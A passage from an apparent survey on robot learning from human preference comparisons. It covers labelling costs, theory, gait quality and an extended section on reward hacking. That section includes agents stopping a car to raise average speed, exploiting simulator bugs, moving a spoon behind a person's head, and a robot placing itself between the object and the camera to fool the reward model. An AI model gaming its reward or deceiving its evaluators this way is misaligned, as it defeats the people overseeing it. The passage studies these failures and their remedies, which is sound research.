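Pre-training on the earlier tasks used many more comparisons than it saved on the new ones. Each of the ten earlier tasks had 25 variations with 6,000 comparisons each, for a total of 1.5 million. A synthetic teacher produced them from the benchmark rewards, so in these experiments the saving depended on ten reward functions that engineers had already written. Hejna and Sadigh note that the data could come from other sources. For example, if a lab has policies for earlier tasks but no rewards, a program can label the clips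 in which a robot performs the right task as preferred. But pre-training can also hinder learning. When a person taught the robot to close a door, PEBBLE made progress, probably because slamming the arm into the door is enough, whereas the pre-trained reward steered the robot towards grasping the handle first.

Starting from stored recordings can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. *OPRIDE* (2026) needs as few as ten on Meta-World tasks. It estimates the values of recorded runs to choose the pairs whose comparison would help most in identifying the best policy, fits a reward to the answers, and uses that reward to score the remaining recordings. The count of ten doesn't include the practice, which was recorded before the first comparison.

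In *PAWS*, this hidden practice amounted to between 120,000 and 910,000 steps, depending on the task, for the best of the SAC policies that made the Meta-World recordings. Having fewer comparisons also limited how selective the policy could be in using the recordings. It did best with 500 comparisons when it concentrated on about 10% of the segments, but with 50 it did better by imitating a larger share, because the learned scores were less reliable and a few wrongly favoured segments could do more damage.

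These savings are available only to a team that already has recordings, perhaps from people steering the robot by remote control. Nabail and colleagues make this point when they list what earlier methods require: reward models from similar tasks, stored movements, human demonstrations or a model of the robot's physics. Their agent starts with none of these and learns only from its own practice and the answers it receives.

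### From comparisons to hours

In the 2017 experiments, contractors took three to five seconds to answer a typical question, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, including the video games. The same speed gives a rough idea of what other budgets would cost:

| Comparisons | Where researchers used this many | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | PEBBLE's backflip | 3–4 minutes |
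| 700 | the robot tasks of 2017 | 35–58 minutes |
| 1,400 | PEBBLE's locomotion tasks | 1.2–1.9 hours |
| 10,000 | easier Meta-World tasks, upper budget | 8–14 hours |
| 50,000 | hardest Meta-World tasks, upper budget | 42–69 hours |

An hour or two of work by untrained people is cheap. The 2017 researchers estimated that 5,000 answers for a video game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. A working week or more of answers for one robot-arm skill would be much more expensive, which is why large sets of comparisons have come from synthetic teachers.

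Human answers can also lead to slightly lower scores than synthetic ones. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two on seven sets of recordings. The average score was 78.6 with synthetic answers and 75.5 with human ones. Scores were similar on most sets, but on one set of walker recordings the score fell from 108 with synthetic answers to 91 with human ones.

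Some rules for choosing questions produce ones that are hard for people to answer. Hejna and Sadigh found that pairs on which the reward models disagreed often looked identical to people, who could not tell apart two slightly different joint positions, even though such pairs may be the most informative in principle. They added a "skip" option, mixed in more random pairs, and let the agent practise longer between batches, which made the person's task easier but required more steps. In a small study, four people each gave 48 answers to train a simulated arm to reach a target. The method worked well when a person's answers agreed with the benchmark reward at least about 75% of the time.

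Hejna and Sadigh also timed whole sessions. Their main participant, an expert, needed about 22 minutes to teach agents to steer a point to a target, 28 for the arm, 45 for closing a window and an hour for closing a door. Those times include waiting while the agents trained, and the participant taught four agents in parallel in each session. In PEBBLE's human experiments, where the researchers did the teaching, no behaviour took more than an hour.

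None of these figures includes the work needed beyond answering the comparisons. Someone has to build the interface, choose the clip length and write instructions, such as the tie-breakers that the 2017 researchers set for the hopper, the walker and the ant. Someone also has to tune the learning algorithm. PEBBLE's learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the networks, was 0.0001 for the quadruped, 0.0005 for the walker and 0.001 for the cheetah. A researcher can try several values on a benchmark and compare the scores, but a new task has no score, and every restart produces new movements that may need new answers.

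Repeating an experiment also multiplies the labelling time. Ten runs with 1,400 human comparisons each would take 12 to 19 hours of answering, and Hejna and Sadigh made only two runs per method with people because collecting the answers took so long. The published labelling times therefore cover one successful run with the method already set up, which makes them closer to the time needed to type in a finished reward formula than to the time needed to design one.

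### What theory promises

A comparison contains less information than a reward, so one might expect an agent to need more practice when it learns from comparisons. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that it need not. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They put a program between the person and an ordinary learning algorithm:

1. The program keeps all the reward functions, from some chosen family, that fit the answers so far.
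2. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a run, the program checks whether those functions roughly agree on how much better or worse the run is than a fixed reference run.
3. If they agree, it passes on that difference and asks nobody.
4. If they disagree, people compare the run with the reference many times. The share of wins reveals the difference, so under the Bradley–Terry model a run that wins 73% of the time is better by 1. The program then drops the functions that no longer fit.

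The learning algorithm takes exactly as many steps in the environment as it would with a true reward. The number of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to

d² / (α² × g²)

where d measures how complicated the family of reward functions is, g is the error in the reward that the algorithm can tolerate, and α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns a reward difference into a probability of winning. The length of practice does not appear. A harder task may need ten times as many steps, but if its reward is no more complicated and the tolerated error stays the same, the bound on human work doesn't change.

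The result also explains why most methods ask people questions while the agent practises. If people judged every run, their workload would grow with the amount of practice. Learning the whole reward first would require clips of good behaviour before there was an agent able to produce them, and finding those clips is as hard as the original problem. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, the learning algorithm explores, and people answer questions only when its discoveries make new ones necessary.

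The guarantee rests on assumptions that are hard to meet with robots. The true reward must belong to the chosen family, the program must be given the curve relating rewards to answers, and the slope α can't be too small. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the slope is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of winning. If the rewards of any two runs differ by at most 1, α is about 0.2 and 1/α² is about 26. If they can differ by 5, α falls to 0.0066 and 1/α² rises to about 23,000. Rewards can differ widely between long runs, so the bound can become too large to be useful. Comparing single steps keeps the differences small, but it's hard for a person to judge a gait from a single moment.

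A small α means that people almost never make mistakes when one run is much better than the other. Wang and colleagues show that if the teacher never makes mistakes, the best policy can be impossible to identify, because perfect answers show which run is better but not by how much. PEBBLE's agents still learned well from a synthetic teacher of this kind, probably because chance plays little part in the benchmark tasks, so the agent rarely has to choose between a gamble and a safe option, and a ranking of many varied clips is enough.

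Practical methods only roughly follow the scheme. No program can keep every neural network that fits a set of answers, so these methods use an ensemble of three and ask about cases where the three disagree, which is a crude version of the second and fourth steps. The three networks can all agree and still be wrong. The proof also requires people to judge the same pair repeatedly, which they do not do in practice. Computation is also a problem for the theory of learning from one answer per episode. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) notes that several earlier algorithms are intractable even for problems with a small number of states.

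## How do agents exploit each kind of reward?

Using fewer human comparisons is worthwhile only if the resulting reward leads to good behaviour. An agent searches for the movements that score highest, but neither a formula nor a reward model scores every movement accurately. Reward hacking begins when the agent finds a movement that scores higher than it should.

### A definition that almost every reward fails

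Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem its first formal definition. They distinguish the *true reward*, which expresses what people want, from the *proxy*, which the agent trains on. Let J(π) be the average return of a policy π. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

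An agent can exploit a reward if switching from one policy to another raises its score but makes it worse at the task. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward is unhackable with respect to the task.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0. The proxy is hackable because the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is safe, provided that the robot cleans each room completely or not at all. In this example, omitting rooms is safe as long as together they are worth no more to the owner than any single rewarded room.

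Even that proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic one day in ten and does nothing else averages 0.1 on both rewards. One that cleans only the kitchen, every day, averages 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two robots in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The result still holds when only near-optimal policies are considered. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, so it applies to a walker only by analogy.

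*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition too restrictive because nearly every imperfect reward counts as hackable under it. It proposes setting a threshold for the true reward and counting only results below it as hacking. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. An agent trained on a hackable reward may never find the policies that make it hackable. Experimenters therefore use a more practical test, in which they train an agent on one reward, score it with another, and see whether the second score falls.

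### Nine flawed formulas

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) ran this test on nine deliberately flawed hand-designed rewards. Two of its four environments involve continuous control. In one, the agent sets the acceleration of self-driving cars on a highway, and in the other, it sets insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The others are a simulated COVID epidemic, in which the agent tightens or loosens social distancing rules, and the video game Riverraid.

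The flaws are of three types. For the walker, the reward has the wrong weight if the penalty for effort is too small, the wrong measure if it rewards average speed when the designer cares about arrival time, and too narrow a scope if it scores only the first two seconds of each run.

| Environment | Flaw in the reward | Type | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sharp transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
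| Highway | Acceleration penalty too small | Weight | No | No |
| Highway | Lane-change penalty too small | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Highway | Average speed replaces commuting time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Highway | Speed counted only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Health cost too small | Weight | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | Weight | No | No |
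| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Measure | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Measure | Yes | No |

Rewards that measured the wrong thing caused problems in three out of four cases, and rewards with the wrong weights did so in one out of four. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers chose how wrong each weight was.

Pan and colleagues then made the agents more capable, mainly by making their networks 100 to 10,000 times as large. More capable agents usually scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. In four of the nine cases, the change was abrupt, and agents above a certain size adopted a different strategy.

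In the merging task, cars from a ramp join a busy road, and the agent controls some of the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose there are 19 cars on the main road and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 20 average 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 average 25, which raises the average for all 20 to 23.75.

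| | Merge | Stop on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed (the flawed reward) | 20 m/s | 23.75 m/s |
| Average time to cover 1 km | 50 seconds | 68 seconds |

The 68-second figure is based on the stranded car taking ten minutes. The longer the car waits, the more time its passengers lose, but it still counts as only one zero among the 20 speeds being averaged. The two measures agree as long as every car keeps moving, so the flaw has no effect until an agent is capable enough to discover that stopping one car speeds up the rest.

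A designer who tested only small agents would have seen nothing wrong. Checking whether the two rewards were correlated wouldn't have helped much either, because the correlation was positive in most of the environments, even for fully trained agents that were hacking the reward. The exception was the merging task with average speed, where the correlation was negative.

The insulin case is less clearly an example of hacking. The agent sets an insulin dose every five minutes, based on the last four hours of glucose readings and doses. The reward penalises the risk of dangerous glucose levels, and larger networks reduced that risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the true reward to be the expected cost to a patient who can't afford the safest treatment, with an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At these prices, a plan that prevents one emergency visit in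 1,000 days saves $1.35 a day, so it costs the patient more overall if it uses more than about four extra units a day. A doctor might still call it the better treatment. The agent reduced the risk it was trained to reduce, and the case counts as hacking only because the researchers put cost ahead of health.

Agents can also exploit the simulator, even when the formula expresses the task well. Pan and colleagues found Riverraid agents that used a bug to halt their plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. Skalse and colleagues cite a simulated cheetah that learned to cartwheel and exceeded all earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

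### Learned rewards that pass the test and fail the task

A learned reward can have flaws that nobody wrote into it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studies how these flaws arise even when comparisons are plentiful and correct. In its three main tasks, a simulated arm had to touch a target (Reacher), feed a person with a spoon (Feeding) or scratch an itch on a person's arm (Itch Scratching). Tien, He and colleagues recorded runs by an expert policy, replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, and had a synthetic teacher compare the resulting runs. For each task, they trained a reward network on 52,326 comparisons, tested it on comparisons of new runs, and used it to train a policy for a million steps.

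| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

These failures come from the learned reward, not from poor training of the policies. On Reacher, the learned reward gave the failing policy a return of 45.0 and the policy trained on the true reward only 3.4. This is reward misidentification, because the reward model predicted comparisons accurately but led to bad behaviour when the agent optimised it.

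In Feeding, nearly every recorded run brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. Suppose the true reward depends only on the distance between spoon and mouth, and let d be the gap in centimetres, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The correct reward uses the absolute distance, −|d|, but a network can fit the recordings just as well with the signed distance, −d:

| Position of the spoon | d | Correct reward, −\|d\| | Learned reward, −d |
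|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | 20 | −20 | −20 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm past the mouth, behind the head | −20 | −20 | 20 |

The two reward formulas agree in every state that the recordings cover. But an agent trained on the second formula moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, as agents trained by Tien and colleagues did.

On Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. The true reward does not depend on joint speed, but speed and reward were slightly correlated in the recordings, and the network gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose that weight is 0.1 and the recorded speeds run from 0 to 5. Speed then changes the learned reward by at most 0.5, which hardly affects the predicted comparisons. But an arm spinning at a speed of 100 earns 10 points per step, far more than it could gain by reaching the target.

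The networks' 52,326 comparisons covered every possible pair among only 324 runs, so further comparisons among those runs would not have revealed what happens behind the head. The teacher also judged all the pairs before the policy began to train, and the 2017 agents did poorly under that condition too.

Learned rewards don't fail this way on every task. On HalfCheetah, the learned reward ranked the good policy above the bad one when it was trained on the largest set of comparisons, although the agent still didn't learn to run well. The true reward there depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input. This is consistent with the good results from comparisons on standard locomotion tasks, whose reward formulas are simple. Feeding also improved with larger reward networks when there were enough comparisons, and in one of Tien and colleagues' other tests the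 agent succeeded 97.3% of the time. The 60.3% result for one network therefore isn't a limit of the method.

### Why low test error is not enough

A learned reward's accuracy is averaged over recorded behaviour, but an agent trained on it searches everything it can do for the highest reward. Suppose 1% of the recorded runs take the spoon behind the head. About 2% of random pairs include such a run, so a reward that wrongly prefers those runs to all others, but is right about everything else, can still predict about 98% of the comparisons, even though an agent trained on it takes the spoon behind the head every time.

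A short calculation shows what a low average error does guarantee. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the policy reaches a situation and how often the recordings contain it. Then

average error for the policy ≤ C × average error on the recordings

because no error can count for more than C times its share in the recordings. If the average error is 0.01 per step and C is 10, the predicted return over 1,000 steps is off by at most 100. If the policy spends time in situations that the recordings don't contain, C is infinite and the inequality guarantees nothing. Training on the reward pushes the policy towards such situations whenever the model overrates them.

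A learned reward that underrates a movement does less damage than one that overrates it, because the agent avoids the movement instead of seeking it out. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) make a similar point about hand-designed rewards in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, writing that most known examples of reward hacking come from rewards that are too optimistic about something.

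Tien and colleagues measured how the errors change as the agent moves away from the recordings, using EPIC, a distance between two rewards that is 0 when they are equivalent. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the recorded movements (0.210 against 0.233), so a test on the recordings alone would have favored it. But it was further from the true reward on the movements that the trained agents produced (0.707 against 0.598).

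When the synthetic teacher sometimes chose the worse run, as a person would, the policies trained on the reward networks deteriorated, even though the networks still predicted new comparisons accurately. Some networks that predicted 99.5% of held-out comparisons correctly led to worse behaviour than others that were trained on fewer comparisons and predicted 98.5% correctly.

### When a means becomes an end

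A learned reward can also go wrong on movements that people have judged often, if they judge a clip by what it leads to. For example, giving a hopper's crouch part of the reward for the leap that follows can speed up learning. But Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that this kind of credit can also ruin the behavior the agent learns.

Their example has three states. The agent begins in a common state that earns 0 per step. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and arrives in an intermediate state that costs 1 point per step. There it can stay, or it can move on to the goal, which earns M points and sends it back to the common state. The best policy always moves on, and earns on average

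ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

With ε at 0.01 and M at 20, this is 0.19 points per step. Now suppose a learned reward is correct everywhere except that it gives the intermediate state 1 point, only a twentieth of the reward for the goal, instead of −1.

| Policy | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 1 |

An agent trained on the learned reward stays in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst possible result under the true reward. The goal is worth far more, but the agent can reach it only about once in 100 steps, while it can collect the intermediate state's small reward at every step.

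Comparisons can produce this error even when the person makes no mistake. Suppose a person compares two single steps from the same state and considers how much reward the agent can still earn afterwards, called the value V. Because the steps start from the same state, the person's choice depends on V(end₁) − V(end₂). The standard model leaves out V and fits the choice using r(end₁) − r(end₂), so the best fit makes r equal to V plus a constant. Marklund and colleagues prove this for unlimited data in which the comparisons link all the states. With longer clips, the model learns a mixture of reward and value.

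A reward equal to V is more dangerous than potential-based shaping because it rewards the agent at every step for staying where it is. In potential-based shaping, an agent that leaves a promising state without succeeding loses the bonus it received for reaching that state.

According to Marklund and colleagues, a task is vulnerable when the agent can't return often to states with high rewards and can linger in states that may lead to high rewards but give little themselves. Steady walking doesn't meet the first condition, because a walker can earn its reward for speed at every step. It is therefore at less risk than a task that ends on success.

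Agents can exploit both hand-designed and learned rewards by collecting reward without completing the task. Marklund and colleagues cite two examples with hand-designed rewards. A simulated bicycle from 1998 earned reward for moving closer to its goal and learned to circle it. A boat in a racing game circled to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the lap. For learned rewards, their best example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent has to climb a ladder to fetch a key. The reward model had learned to score the top of the ladder highly, so the agent stayed there. The equivalent in robot manipulation would be an arm that hovers over a block without grasping it, but Marklund and colleagues ran no robot experiments.

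### Fresh comparisons and penalties

The obvious remedy is to show people what the agent has started to do. Someone comparing a spoon behind the head with a spoon at the mouth will prefer the one at the mouth, even though the signed distance gives a higher reward to the other. Both the 2017 method and PEBBLE rely on such comparisons throughout training.

Tien and colleagues also tried adding new comparisons during training. They started with a reward model trained on old recordings, trained a policy on it, and had the synthetic teacher compare ten new runs with each other and with the old ones. Then they updated the reward model and the policy, and repeated the cycle 50 times. The reward model still predicted comparisons accurately, but the policies performed poorly. They call this test preliminary. The reward model had been fitted to a large set of old comparisons before any new ones were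 added, which may have made it slow to change. Even so, the result shows that new comparisons don't always solve the problem.

Rewards learned from human preferences also depend on what a person can see. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between it and the camera, which the reward model wrongly rewarded. A person watching through the same camera may be unable to correct this error.

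An engineer can try to keep the agent in situations where the reward is accurate, instead of correcting the reward. Tien and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish recorded situations from new ones and penalised the agent for straying from the recordings. They tried four penalty weights between 0.01 and 10, and none helped. The agent could now exploit errors in both networks, and its behaviour got worse.

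Chakraborty and colleagues argue that keeping a policy close to its starting point suits language models better than robots. A language model can already write competently when this training begins, but a robot usually has no reliable policy to stay close to. REBEL therefore constrains the reward model instead, but its extra term offers little protection once an exploit has begun. If the arm has learned to spin, people's answers lower the score for spinning while the extra term raises it. REBEL's higher returns on the walker don't show whether the agent exploited its reward less.

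Another approach is to trust a score less when it is uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, rates each action by

score = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

Here μ is the average value that several networks predict for the action, σ_m is the spread of their predictions, σ_h is the spread of the ratings from different annotators, and λ, α and β are weights. If λ is 2 and the other weights are 0.5, an action with a value of 10 and both spreads at 3 scores 10/7, or about 1.4. An action with a value of 4 and both spreads at 0.5 scores 4/2 = 2, so the agent chooses this safer action.

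When values are negative, the formula favors uncertainty instead of penalizing it. With values of −10 and −4 and the same spreads, the scores are −1.4 and −2, so the agent chooses the action that is both worse and less certain. Reacher's true reward is never positive because it consists of penalties for distance and torque, so an engineer would have to shift the values before using the formula.

Singha's main result comes from a 10 × 10 grid with squares that look rewarding but harm the true objective. The method reduced visits to these squares by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274. However, the annotators were three programs, and Singha wrote one of them to rate the deceptive squares erratically, so the annotators' disagreement marked those squares by design. In a smaller test without this disagreement, visits still fell from 16 to 4, which is better evidence for the idea.

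The evidence on robots is weak. For the walker, Singha treats a return of about 110 as proper walking and the 350 that other algorithms reached as exploitation. An agent earns 110 points from the standard survival bonus alone in less than 0.9 seconds, and 350 points in 2.8 seconds. If the experiment used the standard formula and let episodes run their usual length, none of these agents had learned to walk for long.

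Uncertainty penalties also work only if the networks' predictions differ where they are wrong. Networks trained on the same runs, in which the spoon always approaches from the front, could all learn the signed distance and predict a high reward for a spoon at the back of the head.

### Fewer inputs, or a stated reason

A reward model can't give weight to joint speed if joint speed isn't one of its inputs. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs from the Reacher model, performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed. This didn't help on Feeding, where the problem came from the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the model needs.

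Removing too many inputs from the reward model is also harmful. Without information about the food, the reward model for Feeding learned to reward bringing the spoon close to the mouth and ignored spills, and success fell from 97.3% to 4%. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, because its reward still counted the food that reached the mouth. Leaving an input out of the policy is therefore safer than leaving it out of the reward model.

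Itch Scratching requires the tool to touch the right spot, move by a minimum distance and not press too hard. The network had all the measurements it needed but didn't learn to combine them, even when the researchers gave it more comparisons, made it larger and removed irrelevant inputs. Performance rose sharply once they added a hand-written input that signalled a successful scratch, which in effect meant designing part of the reward by hand.

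People can also say why they prefer a clip. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot that should pick up a large box. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, so a network can predict all the answers from colour. In their method, ReCouPLe, each comparison comes with a reason, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the vector space that represents the clips, and the program splits each clip's reward into a part along that direction and a remainder.

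Suppose one clip has 3 points for size and 2 for colour, and the other has 1 and 0. An ordinary reward model can fit the preference using either difference. ReCouPLe trains the size part to predict the answer, and one version also penalises the squared difference in the remainder, here (2 − 0)² = 4, until colour no longer separates the clips. When the colours changed, ReCouPLe's reward model was up to 1.5 times as accurate as models trained by other methods, and policies performed up to twice as well on tasks for which it had no comparisons. However, each answer takes more effort, and the method can only use reasons people can put into words, while someone who dislikes a gait may not know why.

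Choosing comparisons carefully can make a learned reward less likely to rely on misleading clues, without asking people for their reasons. The method in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) keeps the judged runs in order from best to worst. It picks the new run whose place in the order would give the most information about the reward, then finds that place by repeated comparison. Placing a run in a list of 64 takes about six answers, which imply how it compares with all 64. On five of six grid tasks with misleading clues, the method had the highest average return, and it was misled by the clue less often. The statistical evidence is modest, with five runs per task. One wrong answer can also misplace a run and make many of the implied comparisons wrong.

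### Reading a formula, correcting a network

An engineer can read a formula and work out what happens to the average speed if one car stops, but people often miss such flaws until an agent exploits them. More than half of Booth and colleagues' participants submitted a flawed reward, even though it consisted of only four numbers, and the highway agents changed strategy without warning. Once the car has stopped on the ramp, though, the designer can identify the term responsible, replace average speed with commuting time, and leave the rest of the formula alone. The new formula may also have a loophole, which the designer will discover only by training another agent.

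A flaw in a reward model lies in thousands of network weights that have no individual meaning. Tien and colleagues looked for such flaws with saliency maps, which show how much the reward changes when each input changes slightly. The map for the Feeding task showed that moving the spoon in one direction raised the reward everywhere, even behind the head, where a correct reward would have started to fall. But they knew what a correct map would look like because they had the true reward formula. An engineer working on a new task has no such formula and will probably notice the flaw only when the robot misbehaves.

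Correcting a learned reward, on the other hand, takes no expertise. Anyone can see that a robot holding a spoon behind someone's head is not feeding them, and a reward model that strongly predicted the opposite preference will change a lot when trained on that answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use comparisons in the same way to correct hand-designed rewards, including in Pan and colleagues' environments. However, comparisons only correct errors that someone has seen, so a new agent trained from scratch on the finished reward may behave differently and find errors that the first agent never encountered.

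A program can also watch for exploitation without knowing the true reward. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted policy and raise an alarm when the two differ too much. They rated each detector by the chance that it gives a bad policy a higher alarm score than a good one, so guessing would score 50%. The best results were close to 90%, but every detector they reported fell below 60% on at least one task. An agent that has found a better way to walk also differs from the trusted policy, so a person still has to check its behavior. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and testing the policy itself before relying on it.

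## Which approach produces the behaviour people wanted?

Two walkers with the same benchmark score may move quite differently, so someone has to watch them to find out which one moves as people wanted.

### A perfect score on one leg

When Lee and colleagues trained the Control Suite's walker on the benchmark reward, it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. That reward depends on standing and moving, not on how the walker uses each leg. They also used PEBBLE to train a walker on 200 human comparisons, and it walked on both legs, more like a person. At the 2017 contractors' pace, 200 comparisons would take 10 to 17 minutes.

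The one-legged walk shows a gap in this benchmark reward, but it is weaker evidence about hand-designed rewards in general. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, and nobody rated the two gaits without knowing which reward had produced them. The learned reward also benefited from a person watching for odd movements, whereas nobody revised the hand-designed formula. An engineer who saw the one-legged walk could add a penalty for keeping one foot off the ground too long and retrain.

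*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the paper that introduced QPA, describes two simulated cheetahs that both learned from comparisons and differed only in where those comparisons came from. One learned from a synthetic teacher that scored only forward speed, and it ran aggressively and sometimes rolled over. The other learned from the researchers' own choices and moved more naturally. The synthetic teacher ranked a cheetah that was lying down but still sliding forward above one that was standing still. Learning from comparisons therefore doesn't improve a gait by itself, because a reward learned from a flawed formula's answers inherits the flaw.

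Outsiders could judge such gaits without knowing which policy produced them. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), evaluators make this kind of blind comparison using videos of two policies that start from the same conditions. The researchers found that the judgments were more accurate when evaluators had to explain them in writing. Gait can also be measured. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (2026) argues that designers still tune gait rewards by experience because they lack quantitative standards, and proposes measuring how a robot's joint movements and forces differ from a person's at several walking speeds.

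### Backflips, and a loop with a formula

Preference learning has also produced behaviours for which no benchmark reward exists. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reports training the one-legged hopper to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the researchers' time. It also reports training the Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg with 800 comparisons. PEBBLE's trainers needed only 50 comparisons for the backflip. They could also choose between variants, such as which leg a quadruped waved or which way a robot spun, so the results didn't arise by chance during exploration.

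According to the 2017 paper, it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for these behaviours, but the experiments didn't test that. The hopper's state includes the angle of its torso and the speed at which it turns, so an engineer might start with

reward = backward turning speed while the foot is off the ground

The first agent might spin well but land on its head, and the engineer would then add a reward term for landing upright. An hour of comparisons is enough to teach a backflip, but neither team timed an engineer, or a program that writes rewards, on the same task, so the results don't show that writing the reward would take longer.

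Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, did write a formula for their manoeuvre. They wanted a small drone to fly a powerloop, a continuous vertical circle, and rewarded it with

0.5 × speed along the circle − 3 × distance from the circle's plane − small penalties for jerky commands

One policy learned from a hand-designed reward formula, two from comparisons by a synthetic teacher that used the formula, and one from 1,000 comparisons by a person. All four flew the loop on a real 220-gram drone without further training, so a formula was good enough to produce the manoeuvre. Collecting the person's comparisons took 4 hours and 43 minutes, including the training between them.

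The person who compared the clips had also designed the formula, but often preferred the clip it scored lower. Excluding ties, the person chose the clip with the higher formula score in 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, when guessing would give 50%. Merk and colleagues conclude that the formula doesn't capture qualities such as smoothness and timing. The figure probably overstates the problem, since the program chose many of the pairs because its reward models made conflicting predictions about them, and such pairs tend to be close calls. Nobody measured how often the same person would repeat a choice, so some of the disagreement may come from inconsistency. The researchers also didn't ask outsiders whether the loop learned from human choices looked better than the one learned from the formula.

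The team then taught the drone a new manoeuvre, a vertical figure of eight, from new human comparisons alone, without writing a formula or changing any settings. This is good evidence that the method is convenient.

### Teaching a driving style

A reward model that is trained to reproduce a person's ranking of whole runs might capture style better than one trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. Muslimani and colleagues turned the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the agreement score that helped their participants tune Lunar Lander, into a loss called Soft-TAC:

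loss = 1 − average of [y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))]

G₁ and G₂ are the returns that the model predicts for two runs, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first run and −1 if they preferred the second. Tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, and α controls how quickly it approaches those limits. The loss approaches 0 when the model ranks every pair as the person did and 2 when it ranks every pair the opposite way.

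Soft-TAC differs from cross-entropy mainly in how it handles answers that contradict a confident prediction. The table shows how strongly one answer changes the predicted gap when α is 1.

| Predicted return of the preferred run minus that of the other | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.0002 |

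With cross-entropy, the answers that the reward model predicted worst change it the most, while with Soft-TAC they barely change it. Soft-TAC therefore helps if people gave those answers by accident. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, as α grows without limit, mistakes don't change which reward is best, provided that people judge each pair correctly more often than not and some available reward fits all the correct answers. But Soft-TAC may also limit the effect of a valid correction. If a reward model strongly favours a spoon behind the head over one at the mouth, a person's answer to the contrary would barely change the model.

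The table compares agents trained on the two kinds of learned reward with agents trained on each environment's default reward.

| Task | Measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Default reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher | Return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper | Return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7 | Lap time | 270.7 s | 277.7 s | 276.0 s |

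On the first three tasks, where people supplied the judgments, the differences between the two losses weren't statistically significant, and both learned rewards did much worse than the default reward. For Reacher and Hopper, the comparisons came from an existing set of ratings, so nobody judged the new agents' behaviour.

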